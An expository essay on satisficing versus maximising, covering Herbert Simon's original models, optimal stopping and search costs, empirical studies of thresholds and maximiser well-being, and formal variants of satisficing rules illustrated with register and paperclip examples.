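# Satisficing versus maximising: why an agent that only needs a good-enough action can still act badly

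## What is satisficing?

Satisficing is choosing an option because it is good enough, whether or not a better one exists. The social scientist Herbert Simon proposed it in the 1950s as an account of how people decide when they cannot work out which option is best. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have since adapted the idea, and the term now covers several decision rules. These rules largely agree when every outcome is certain, but they differ under uncertainty, where some of them allow an agent to take a reckless gamble even though a safe and better option is available.

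Suppose two travellers want dinner in an unfamiliar town. The first wants the best dinner in town, so she lists all forty restaurants, reads their menus and reviews, estimates how much she would enjoy each one, and goes to the one with the highest estimate. The second wants a hot meal for under $25 within ten minutes' walk. He walks down the main street, finds the first two places too expensive, and sits down in the third without checking whether the fourth is better. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011) explains his choice by the effort of finding out more, which can easily outweigh the benefit of a better dinner. The same essay concedes that this reasoning is less obvious for choosing a university, and perhaps unpersuasive where a life is at stake.

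Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standard. Most actions could turn out in more than one way, so decision theorists work with expected utility, or E[U], which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility equals euros, the gamble's expected utility is ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the loss were twice as likely as the win, the expected utility would be 0.

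A maximiser takes the available action with the highest expected utility. A satisficer accepts any action that meets a threshold, t, even if a better one exists. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the term to Dembo's 1931 work in German and Lewin's 1935 writing in English.

This definition of a satisficer doesn't specify what about an action has to reach t when the action could have several outcomes. Simon gave a specific but easily missed answer in 1955.

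### The chooser Simon objected to

Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) begins by describing the "economic man" around whom economists of the time built their theories. They assumed that he knew nearly everything relevant about his circumstances, had stable and well-organised preferences, and could calculate which course of action would take him highest on his own scale of preferences.

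Spelled out, the demands are severe. The chooser must be able to say exactly which outcomes could follow from each action, so nothing unforeseen can ever happen to him. He must attach a pay-off to every outcome and be able to say, of any two, whether one is better than the other or just as good. And unless he is willing to judge each action by its worst case alone, he must know either what the action will lead to or the probability of everything it might lead to. Simon's complaint was about evidence. He saw none that people facing a choice of any complexity do these calculations, or could do them. (He allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind, which is hard to rule out.)

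Simon's doubts about maximising dated back to a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which he recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). The school board and the public works department ran the playgrounds together and seemed to agree about what they were for, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. According to his economics books, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar spent on each did equal good. The two managers couldn't do this because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. One of them thought of a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, and the other as a place where children play with adult guidance.

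Milton Friedman defended the standard theory by arguing that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic so long as its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose at hand. As Artinger and colleagues point out, Simon was interested instead in the process by which people actually decide, especially when the standard theory's conditions fail.

### What he put in its place

Simon relaxed the demands on the chooser one at a time, beginning with the pay-offs. His chooser grades each outcome as satisfactory (1) or unsatisfactory (0) instead of scoring it on a finer scale. The aspiration level is the boundary between the two grades. For some problems Simon allowed three grades, such as win, draw and lose.

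Coarse grading saves work because the chooser can start from satisfactory outcomes, look for an action that might lead to them, and gather information about that action only. Chess players do something like this in the middle of a game. White has in mind a class of clearly won positions, spots a move that could reach one of them, and checks Black's replies to that move. If some reply spoils the plan, White drops the move and tries another. Simon tried this procedure on two middle-game positions. There are about 10²⁴ legal sequences of sixteen moves, eight for each side, but he roughly estimated that he had to examine fewer than 100.

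In the standard model, the chooser evaluates every action before picking one. Simon's chooser examines actions one at a time and takes the first he finds satisfactory, as a chess player who sees a forced mate plays it without worrying whether there is another. His choice therefore depends on the order in which he examines the actions, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of that order for chess. Artinger and colleagues report that in later life Simon thought "the best so far" summarised the idea better than "good enough". The phrase fits because the option that ends the search is better than every option the chooser has already rejected.

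Finally, the threshold, or aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon called this a vague principle and left the formal definition open. A rising level reduces the acceptable options to a few, while a falling level eventually makes some option acceptable, so that the search can end. The chooser can also respond to failure by keeping the same standard and searching more widely, and Simon described organisms that rely more on this response as more persistent. Whether persistence is more rational depends on how much time and resources searching takes and how to weigh these against the value of the outcome, and Simon's central argument was that the chooser generally knows neither.

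Satisficing can also handle goods that have no common scale. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is. A maximiser has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for more of another, such as how much prestige would make up for a worse climate. A satisficer can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all of them.

### Selling a house

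Simon's running example is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the obvious objection that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, even though both count as satisfactory.

Simon gave more than one defence of treating offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable. The seller often does not face both at once, and must answer the $16,000 offer before he learns whether anyone will bid $25,000. Money beyond a certain point may also add so little to the seller's welfare that the two grades, acceptable and unacceptable, approximate his real preferences well enough. Neither defence covers a seller who has both offers and cares about the difference, but Simon did not ask that seller to settle for less. In the paper's appendix, a seller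 who receives several acceptable offers on the same day takes the highest. The threshold in this example only determines when the seller stops waiting.

A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best threshold. Each day, the best acceptance price is the amount he can expect to get if he refuses that day's offer and sets his prices well from the next day on. Suppose he has three days left and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and on the third day he must accept whatever offer comes.

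| Day | Lowest price worth accepting | What the day is worth on average before the offer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | anything | (12,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $15,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000) / 3 = $16,000 |
| 1 | $16,000 | (16,000 + 16,000 + 18,000) / 3 ≈ $16,667 |

The calculation works backwards from the last day. On day 2 the seller should refuse a bid of $12,000 because the last day is worth $15,000, which is why the first term in the second row is 15,000. On day 1 he should refuse even a bid of $15,000. He looks like a satisficer on any single day, since he has a threshold and answers yes or no to each bid, but he is maximising over the three days.

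The trouble is what he had to know. Using an acceptance price takes no knowledge of the future at all, but calculating the best one takes, in Simon's judgement, virtually complete information about the probabilities of offers in every later period. An ordinary seller does something cruder. He settles on a date by which he will sell and a price he is sure he can get by then. He starts high, at $20,000 perhaps, watches bids of $13,000 and $14,500 come in, brings his price down to $16,000 and then to $15,000, and sells to the first buyer who beats it. He never calculates a probability. (In his Nobel lecture Simon placed the house sale in his 1956 paper, but it is in the 1955 one.)

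### The organism in the maze

The word "satisfice" does not appear in the 1955 paper. Simon used it a year later in the sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, where he concluded that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize'". People usually explain the word as a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

The first paper dealt with the limits of the chooser, and the sequel with the chooser's surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts these surroundings among the most important factors in Simon's theory of limited rationality. They matter because a very simple rule can be adequate in one kind of world and fatal in another.

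Simon imagined an organism that needs only food and wanders through a branching maze where a few of the junctions hold a meal. It can see only a short way ahead, so it explores until food comes into view, goes straight there, eats, and later starts again. Its chance of surviving from one meal to the next depends on two features of the maze, the share of junctions with food (p) and the number of new paths leading on from each junction (d). It also depends on how many moves ahead the organism can see (v) and how many moves it can make before it starves (H).

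Each step forward brings d^v new junctions into view. The organism must keep v moves in reserve to reach whatever it sees, so it has H − v moves for exploring, and the chance that it finds nothing in time is (1 − p)^((H − v) × d^v). If p = 0.01, d = 3, v = 2 and H = 22 (illustrative numbers again), 20 exploratory moves reveal 180 junctions, and the organism starves with probability 0.99^180, about 16%. Doubling its reserves to 44 moves lowers the risk to about 2%. Keeping the reserves at 22 but letting it see one junction further lowers the risk to about 0.6%. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, supports this, finding that vision matters a lot where resources are rare, as does moving in a fairly direct line.

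The organism does not have to find the richest food or the shortest route. Simon then gave it other needs. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life*, he described the 1956 paper as a model of how an organism could meet many needs at a satisfactory level and survive. An organism that needs both food and water does not have to know how much water a meal is worth. It has to refill each store before that store runs out. The paper calls a path "satisficing" if it satisfies all the needs at some specified level. Simon thought natural selection worked in much the same way. Collins, in *Simon's Models of My Life*, quotes him as saying that survivors need only be "fit enough", which means fitter than the competitors that lost.

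### Every possible outcome must pass

Satisficing is usually defined, in brief, as choosing "an option that meets the aspiration level". Simon put it that way in his Nobel lecture, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses much the same wording. This definition is enough for choosing a restaurant with its menu in the window, but it is incomplete for an action that might turn out well or badly.

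In his 1955 paper, Simon stated the rule more exactly, as two steps. The agent first searches for a set of possible outcomes, S′, that are all satisfactory. It then searches for an action whose possible outcomes all lie in S′. If "satisfactory" means a utility of at least t, an action passes only when its worst possible outcome has a utility of at least t. Simon added that there may be no such action, or more than one.

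Simon's rule doesn't use averages or probabilities. Suppose the seller's threshold is $15,000, with utility equal to dollars, and he can choose between a sure $15,500 and a buyer who offers to toss a coin and pay either $8,000 or $30,000. The coin toss is worth $19,000 on average, which is above the threshold, but the rule requires the seller to refuse it because he might get just $8,000. He would have to refuse even if the chance of getting $8,000 were one in a thousand. An agent that accepts any action with E[U] ≥ t follows a different rule, though it is also called a satisficer. The section "What exactly has to be good enough?" covers the later versions.

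Simon's rule resembles the max-min rule, which he listed among the classical rules. The max-min rule chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is best. Simon's satisficer also judges actions by their worst outcomes, but it accepts any action whose worst outcome reaches a threshold t. For actions with several possible consequences, he called this threshold a "minimum guaranteed pay-off".

The all-outcomes rule requires a guarantee of a good result, which the organism in the maze usually lacks. No exploratory move is certain to lead to a meal, and only once the organism sees food does it have a path that is sure to end well. The rule therefore cannot be a complete guide to action. In the 1955 paper, when the rule leaves a choice undecided, the agent has to lower its aspiration level and search for further options.

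Simon had a little evidence that people want the guarantee. In what he called a spirit of crude empiricism, he gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the probability of either. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options given and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

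## When is it better to stop at good enough?

Looking at options takes time, money and patience. When these are counted, stopping early is often better than looking at everything, and in simple cases the best possible policy is a threshold rule.

### The best place to stop

Suppose a searcher sees one offer at a time. Each offer is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. She can look as often as she likes and go back to any offer she has already seen. Her utility is the value of the offer she takes, minus c for each look.

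Say her best offer so far is x. Another look helps only if the next offer beats x, which happens with probability 1 − x. When it does, it beats x by (1 − x)/2 on average. So one more look brings an average gain of (1 − x)²/2, and she should take it only if that gain exceeds c. The two are equal when

x = 1 − √(2c)

and this is her cut-off: she should accept the first offer above it. (She needn't think further ahead than one look. Her best offer can only rise, so a look that isn't worth its price now won't be worth it later either.)

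If c = 0.02, then √0.04 = 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.8. One offer in five is at least that good, so the search takes five looks on average and costs 0.10. The offer she accepts is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9, leaving 0.8 after the cost of searching. This equals the cut-off because an offer of 0.8 leaves her indifferent between accepting it and searching on, so searching on must also be worth 0.8 to her.

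Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Average number of looks | Average offer accepted | Search cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first offer) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | −0.01 |

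It is worse to set the threshold too high than too low. Setting it 0.1 too high reduces the net payoff by 0.05, while setting it 0.1 too low reduces it by less than 0.02. A searcher who accepts anything above 0.5 does much better than one who holds out for 0.95, and one who insists on the top 2% of offers does worse than one who never searches. Fixing the number of looks in advance doesn't help either. The best such plan is to take the best of six offers, which nets about 0.74.

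This searcher, like the house-seller who works backwards from his last day, is a maximiser even though he uses a threshold. Artinger and colleagues trace this approach from the appendix of Simon's 1955 paper, through the economist George Stigler's 1961 work on search, to the statistical theory of optimal stopping. The usual answer in that literature is a fixed threshold.

The answer changes if the searcher knows less. In the "secretary problem", an employer interviews candidates in random order, can only rank them against each other, and can't go back to anyone she doesn't hire on the spot. To have the best chance of hiring the best candidate, she should reject the first 37% and then hire the first one who is better than all of them. She bases her threshold on the candidates she has seen, so she doesn't need to know in advance how good candidates tend to be. But 37% is the right figure only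 if she cares solely about getting the best candidate. Artinger and colleagues report that Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller studied employers with other goals, such as hiring someone who is good on average, and found that they should stop looking sooner.

### Why the formula does not replace Simon's chooser

Maximising with search costs included requires knowledge that satisficing does not. The cut-off of 0.8, like the house-seller's best prices, depends on knowing both the distribution of offers and c. Suppose the searcher is wrong about the offers, which really run from 0 to 0.75. No offer will ever reach 0.8, so if she trusts her calculation she will search for ever. (The right cut-off would have been about 0.58.) Simon's chooser lowers his aspiration level when nothing turns up, so he eventually accepts an offer without having to find out what was wrong with his beliefs.

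She could revise her beliefs about the offers as she learns and then recalculate, but that takes work too, and deciding how much of it to do can start a regress. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the simplest description, the saver's options are sums of money. But she can also think before she picks a sum, and some ways of thinking take more effort than others, so a fuller description includes ways of thinking among her options. Choosing well among those also takes thought, so the description then has to include ways of choosing how to think, and so on. Each description improves on the previous one for the same reason, so there is no obvious level at which to stop. The economist John Conlisk made the same point when he argued that if computation uses scarce resources, so does computing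 how much computation to do.

Theorists have tried to resolve this regress mathematically. Lipman (1991) showed that if we extend the hierarchy of problems far enough, typically through uncountably many levels, it settles into a limit that contains every option the agent has, including every way of deliberating. The agent should then take the best option in the limit. Mongin (2000) proved that, under certain conditions, deliberation at every level above some point leads to the same action, so the higher levels can be ignored. Thorstad doubts that either picture describes the agents the theory was meant for. That doubt seems justified, since someone who can't compare forty restaurants can't work out the limit of an uncountable hierarchy either.

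Satisficers face the regress too, since picking a threshold is a decision, and so is deciding to satisfice. But a satisficer can apply her rule to her own thinking. She thinks until she has a way of choosing that seems good enough, and then she uses it. If a maximiser stops thinking at some level without having shown that it was the best place to stop, she has satisficed at that level. Simon took a similar view in his Nobel lecture. He said that people can satisfice by finding the optimal solution to a simplified problem or a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one, and he thought neither approach was better in general.

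Stopping at good enough can still lead to a bad choice, even when it is a sensible method. Thorstad imagines a conference-goer who wants a hotel room under $150, within five miles, with three stars and breakfast. She rejects an excellent $100 room with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and books a barely acceptable one at the top of her price range. She would probably change her mind if someone pointed this out. Simon called behaviour rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, which would make her booking rational because her method was. Thorstad objects that the method and the booking should be judged separately. The method may have been sensible, given how little time a hotel room deserves, even though the booking may have been a mistake.

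### Risk and uncertainty

A rough threshold rule can do as well as a careful calculation, or better. Artinger and colleagues reviewed more than sixty years of research and concluded that how often this happens depends mostly on what the chooser can know. Under what they call risk, she knows every option, every possible outcome and its probability. She can then calculate the best action, and a satisficer who skips the calculation will usually do worse. The exception is the case worked through above, in which she has to pay to find the options.

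Under uncertainty, an agent can't list everything that might happen. Leonard Savage, who gave expected-utility theory one of its standard foundations, gave planning a picnic as an example and thought his theory shouldn't be applied to such cases. Other, related problems are well defined but too large to solve. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through fifty cities has more than 10⁶² routes to compare. Always going to the nearest unvisited city can give him an excellent route, though he won't know whether it is the best.

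Simple rules succeed partly because they save effort, but some also give more accurate answers. When a model is estimated from data, its average squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and noise that no model could remove. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the model's predictions over many samples of data, and variance is the error from fitting the model to one particular sample. Under risk, where the probabilities are known, there is nothing to estimate and so no variance, which means that bias can only make a rule less accurate. Under uncertainty, a simple rule with some bias and little variance can be more accurate than a sophisticated one with less bias and more variance.

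In investment, Harry Markowitz's mean-variance method calculates the best way to divide money among assets. For 25 assets, it needs 350 estimates: 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 measures of how each pair moves together. Putting the same amount in each asset needs none. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found that Markowitz's method would need about 250 years of stock data to outperform equal division with 25 assets, and 500 years with 50. Markowitz himself split his retirement savings equally. Equal division isn't strictly satisficing, because it has neither a threshold nor a search, so the result supports simple rules in general rather than satisficing in particular.

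Marketing managers use a simple rule to predict which customers will come back. They expect another purchase only from customers who have bought something within a set number of days. Wübben and von Wangenheim set out to show that a standard statistical model would outperform this rule, but in three industries the rule predicted as well or better. Artinger, Gigerenzer and others later compared methods on 60 datasets and found that this kind of rule was the best single method for predicting future events, ahead of logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning technique that averages many decision trees.

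Used-car dealers set prices using Simon's falling aspiration level. Artinger and Gigerenzer found that virtually all the online dealers they studied start with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sells. As a result, a dealer may have two nearly identical cars at different prices because one has been on the lot longer. Dealers in dense, competitive markets cut sooner, which makes sense because they find out faster that a price is too high. This shows that sellers use the rule and adjust it sensibly, but not whether another rule would earn them more.

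The wider record warrants caution, partly because the reviewers ran several of these tests themselves. Most of the tests are of prediction, such as whether a customer will return, and the reviewers admit that researchers chose such tasks for convenience. Choosing a job or a house by threshold has been tested much less. The advantage also depends on how much data there is. Şimşek and Buckmann compared methods on 63 datasets and found that simple rules did well when data were scarce but lost their lead as the samples grew.

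### Do people stop at a threshold?

A person's final choice doesn't show whether she satisficed. She may have picked an inferior option because she never looked at the better one, or because she looked at it and misjudged it. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) designed an experiment to distinguish these two cases. They concluded that most of their subjects search one item at a time and stop once they find one that is good enough.

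New York University students chose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 amounts of money, each written out in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions. At the end, they received the value of their choice in two rounds drawn at random. With no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices and missed the best option almost 38% of the time. On average, the option they chose was worth $3.12 less than the best one. On lists of 40 sums with seven operations each, they missed the best option 65% of the time.

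In a second version with 76 students, Caplin and colleagues tracked the search itself. A student could change her selection at any time within two minutes, and the computer paid her for whatever she had selected at a random moment, which she learned only afterwards. This gave her a reason to keep the best option found so far selected at all times. If students were searching item by item, each switch should have been to a larger amount, and 68 of the 76 switched to larger amounts clearly more often than chance would produce. The researchers then estimated a stopping level for each type of list, from about $6 for ten hard sums to about $15.50 for forty easy ones. Students kept searching when below the level and stopped when above it in about 86% of observations with easy sums and 78% with hard ones, compared with 50% for random stopping. These figures overstate the theory's fit a little, since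 the researchers estimated the levels from the same data.

Other explanations fit the students' behaviour less well. Students who found a large amount straight away stopped quickly, so they weren't searching for a fixed time. It also seems unlikely that they examined every sum and missed the best one through arithmetic mistakes. A model that assumed this predicted they would miss the best of forty hard sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

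The thresholds people use are only partly optimal. Students set lower levels when the sums were harder, as they should if each look takes more effort. However, they also set higher levels on longer lists, although the optimal level doesn't depend on the list's length. The amounts followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4, and for easy sums the stopping level was $9.54 on lists of ten and $15.54 on lists of forty. For both levels to be optimal, a look would have to cost a student about 36 cents on the short list and 8 cents on the long one, even though the sums were equally easy. Under the payment scheme, further searching also became less likely to affect a student's earnings as time passed, so her level should have fallen. Caplin and colleagues found no good evidence that it did. They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb that works tolerably in many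 settings, as Simon originally proposed.

Rules of thumb fail in characteristic ways. About half the students in this version worked down the screen from the top, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom.

### Are people who maximise better off?

Some psychologists treat maximising as a personality trait that people have to different degrees. In 2002 Barry Schwartz and colleagues published the Maximization Scale, a questionnaire that measures this trait and counts low scorers as satisficers. Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz used 11 of the scale's items in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), a study of students looking for their first jobs. They recruited 548 final-year students at 11 colleges and universities in November 2001, and surveyed them again in February and May.

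Students in the upper half of the maximising scale found jobs paying an average of $44,515 a year, 20% more than the $37,085 average for the lower half. The pay gap remained after the researchers allowed for university rank, grades and subject, and the maximisers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. But they were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, at 7.02 against 7.58 on a nine-point scale, and more anxious, tired and worried throughout the search. They wished they had pursued more options and fantasised more about jobs they weren't applying for.

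The study can't settle whether maximising is worthwhile. The salary analysis rests on fewer than a quarter of the students who started. Iyengar and colleagues asked about satisfaction before anyone had begun work, so the answers concern the offer and the search, not the job itself. They also didn't randomly assign students to maximise. The high scorers already felt worse in November, though dwelling on other options still predicted dissatisfaction after the researchers accounted for this.

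Later critics challenged the questionnaire itself. Some of its items have little to do with wanting the best, such as one about having trouble writing letters to friends. In *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008) wrote a nine-item scale that kept closer to the definition of maximising, and gave both scales to 191 students. Higher scores on the old scale correlated modestly with lower life satisfaction (−0.24), while scores on the new one had almost no correlation with it (0.04). The new scale also better predicted how thoroughly students said they had searched when choosing things like a college or a car, though those who scored high on it were still somewhat more prone to regret.

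Part of the trouble was that some questionnaires on maximising included items about finding decisions difficult. Cheek and Goebel (2020), in *What does it mean to maximize?*, ran two studies with 639 people and found that a later scale of "decision difficulty" correlated at 0.85 or more with an existing scale of indecisiveness. A questionnaire that counts indecision as part of maximising will make maximisers look unhappy even if they aren't. Schwartz came to accept much of this. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, reviewed 11 rival scales and proposed keeping only two components, the goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching widely for it.

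Separating wide search from high standards matters because the two seem to relate differently to well-being. A meta-analysis described in *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making* found that people who search widely tend to have lower well-being, while wanting the best has a weaker and sometimes positive link. Turner, Rim and colleagues (2012), in *The Maximization Inventory*, measured satisficing on its own scale rather than as a low maximising score, and found that it went with good psychological adjustment. These findings are roughly what one would expect, since high standards take no effort until someone looks for an option that meets them. But they are correlations, and it may be that unhappy people search more, rather than that searching makes people unhappy.

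## What exactly has to be good enough?

Simon's published rule accepts an action only if all of its possible outcomes are satisfactory. His 1953 draft of the paper, written for the RAND Corporation, lists this rule and two weaker ones. The first accepts an action if every possible outcome has a pay-off of at least k, the second if its average pay-off is at least k, and the third if the probability of a pay-off below k is no more than some small number ε. Simon offered them in passing as variants of one idea, and in 1955 he kept only the first.

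They are not variants of one idea, because they accept different actions. People now call agents that follow any of them satisficers, and sometimes extend the name to two further rules that maximise something. With t for the threshold, and "| a" meaning "if the agent takes action a", the five rules are:

1. The guarantee. Accept a if U ≥ t in every outcome a might have. In its general form, every possible outcome must pass a goal predicate G, a yes-or-no test with no degrees between.
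2. The expected-utility satisficer. Accept a if E[U | a] ≥ t.
3. The probability threshold. Accept a if P(U ≥ t | a) ≥ p, where p is a fixed number such as 0.95. (Simon's ε is 1 − p.)
4. The target-probability maximiser. Take the a with the highest P(U ≥ t | a).
5. The capped-utility maximiser. Take the a with the highest E[min(U, t) | a], where min(U, t) is whichever of U and t is smaller.

The target-probability maximiser and the capped-utility maximiser both look for the best action, so strictly speaking they are not satisficers. They are called satisficers because how far an outcome exceeds t makes no difference to them. If t is nine units, ten units are worth no more to them than nine.

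### Proving that the goal is met

The purest form of the guarantee comes from work on machines that rewrite their own code. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes an agent that reasons in formal logic and takes an action a only if it can prove that a achieves its goal G. This condition is written ⊢ (a → G), where ⊢ means "there is a proof that".

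For example, suppose a computer has two registers, which are memory slots that each hold a number, and the goal is for the two numbers to sum to 8 and multiply to 12. Each available action writes a pair of numbers into the registers. If one number is x, the other must be 8 − x, so x(8 − x) = 12, and x is either 2 or 6. Writing 2 and 6 in either order meets the goal. Writing 3 and 5 fails because the product is 15. A goal predicate is either satisfied or not, so writing 3 and 5 fails as badly as writing 100 and 100, even though it comes closer.

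This agent is a satisficer in the plainest sense. Once it has proved that one action will achieve G, it has no reason to look for a better one, because no action can do better than that. Its standard is a little stricter than Simon's, though, because it won't take an action it can't prove will work, even if the action is sure to work.

### From proof to probability

Now suppose the registers are faulty. Each one independently stores the right number with probability 0.97, and otherwise stores something that prevents G. No action provably achieves G any more, so the proof-based agent never acts. To do anything useful with these registers, an agent needs a weaker standard, and it isn't obvious which one.

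Writing 2 and 6 now works with probability 0.97², or about 0.94. That counts as achieving G if the agent requires a probability of 0.9, but not if it requires 0.95. G specifies the contents of two registers but not how sure anyone should be of them, so the agent's designer has to supply p separately. Simon's draft left the size of ε open.

One could avoid choosing p by having the agent make G as likely as it can. But that gives the agent something to maximise again, because the probability of G comes in degrees even though G itself doesn't, and this changes its behaviour a good deal. Suppose the agent can also check the registers once and rewrite any that are wrong. Each register then ends up right with probability 1 − 0.03² = 0.9991, and both do with probability of about 0.998. With p = 0.9, the agent may write the numbers once and leave. An agent that maximises the probability of G has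 to check, and keep checking for as long as that raises the probability at all. (The section "Does a goal that can be fully met keep an agent from going too far?" follows this up.)

Proofs can also be combined in a way that probabilities can't. If the agent can prove that the first register will be right and that the second will be right, it can prove that both will be. But if p = 0.95 and each faulty register is right with probability 0.97, each one meets the threshold while the pair, at 0.94, does not. In a longer plan of fifty independent steps that each succeed with probability 0.99, every step meets the threshold, but the whole plan works only about 60% of the time. A designer who sets p therefore also has to decide whether it applies to a single step, a whole plan or everything the agent will ever do, a choice that makes no difference when the agent needs proof.

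For a yes-or-no goal, a threshold on expected utility is equivalent to a threshold on probability, so it isn't a third way of reading "achieves G". Let U be 1 if G holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then E[U] = 1 × P(G) + 0 × (1 − P(G)) = P(G), so requiring an expected utility of at least 0.9 is the same as requiring a probability of at least 0.9. The two rules differ only when some successes are worth more than others. An action with a high chance of failure can then still meet the expected-utility threshold if success would be valuable enough.

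### Ten paperclips on average

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and its threshold is 9. It can choose from four actions, the last of which is a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise makes none.

| Action | Worst outcome | E[U] | P(U ≥ 9) | E[min(U, 9)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure plan: 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Mixed: 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise 8 | 8 | 9.8 | 0.9 | 8.9 |
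| Risky: 9 with probability 0.96, otherwise 0 | 0 | 8.64 | 0.96 | 8.64 |
| Long shot: 10¹⁰¹ with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The long shot will almost certainly produce nothing, and its payoff of 10¹⁰¹ is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually put at around 10⁸⁰. But its expected utility is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × 10¹⁰¹ = 10, which is above 9, so the expected-utility satisficer accepts it. The satisficer also accepts the sure plan and the mixed action, and its rule gives it no reason to prefer any of the three. It rejects the risky action, which would have made nine paperclips 96% of the time.

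The other rules all reject the long shot. The guarantee accepts only the sure plan, while a probability threshold of 0.95 accepts both the sure plan and the risky action. The target-probability maximiser and the capped-utility maximiser both take the sure plan. Whenever some action is certain to reach the threshold t, both maximisers take such an action, as the guarantee requires. For the capped-utility maximiser, this is because min(U, t) can never be more than t, and its average equals t only if U is certain to reach t.

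Take the sure plan away and they all disagree. The guarantee then accepts nothing. The expected-utility satisficer accepts the mixed action and the long shot. The probability threshold accepts only the risky action, and the target-probability maximiser takes it. The capped-utility maximiser takes the mixed action, because it gives nearly full marks for eight paperclips, whereas the target-probability maximiser counts eight as no better than none. (An ordinary maximiser takes the long shot whether or not the sure plan is there.)

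The capped-utility maximiser applies its cap before averaging, while the expected-utility satisficer in effect applies it afterwards. They are easy to confuse because both can be described as agents that don't care about utility above t. Capped utility reduces any utility above 9 to 9 and then takes the average, so the 10¹⁰¹ paperclips count as 9 before being multiplied by their tiny probability. The expected-utility satisficer behaves as if it were maximising the capped expectation min(E[U], t), and the enormous outcome has already raised the average to 10 by the time the cap applies. The sure plan, the mixed action and the long shot all have a capped expectation of exactly 9.

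In general, E[min(U, t)] ≤ min(E[U], t). An action with a capped utility of t therefore always passes the expected-utility test, but an action can pass that test with a capped utility of nearly zero. (The capped expectation also gives advice that a bare threshold doesn't. If no action reaches t, an agent that maximises min(E[U], t) takes the one with the highest expected utility, while an agent with only a threshold has nothing it may do.)

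The rules also differ in how much the agent has to know, which was Simon's original concern. The guarantee requires a list of possible outcomes and a verdict on whether each is good enough. A probability threshold or a target probability requires the same verdicts plus probabilities, and capped utility adds a finer scale for outcomes below t. The expected-utility satisficer keeps the least of the simplicity of Simon's chooser, because it needs probabilities and a full scale, including how much better 10¹⁰¹ paperclips are than ten. It does the same work as a maximiser for each action it considers, and saves effort only by considering fewer actions.

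### Aiming at a target you don't know

Two results in decision theory seem to show that maximising utility is the same as trying to reach a target.

Let X be the amount of money an action brings, which is uncertain, and let U(x) be the utility of receiving x. Suppose that U is bounded and never falls as x rises. Rescale it to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect any choice. U now has all the properties of a cumulative distribution function, the function that gives the probability that a random number is at most x. (It also has to satisfy a technical condition on how it behaves at jumps.) So there is a random number T, which we can take to be independent of X, such that P(T ≤ x) = U(x). Call T the target. Then

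E[U(X)] = Σ P(X = x) × U(x) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = P(X ≥ T)

where the sums run over all the amounts x that the action might bring. The last step relies on independence. It makes the probability of getting x and having a target no higher than x equal to the product of the two separate probabilities. The action with the highest expected utility is therefore the action most likely to meet the random target.

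For example, suppose the possible prizes are $0, $50 and $100, with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. The matching target is $50 with probability 0.7 and $100 with probability 0.3. A sure $50 meets the target with probability 0.7. A coin flip between $0 and $100 meets it only if it pays $100, which has probability 0.5. These probabilities equal the expected utilities of the two options.

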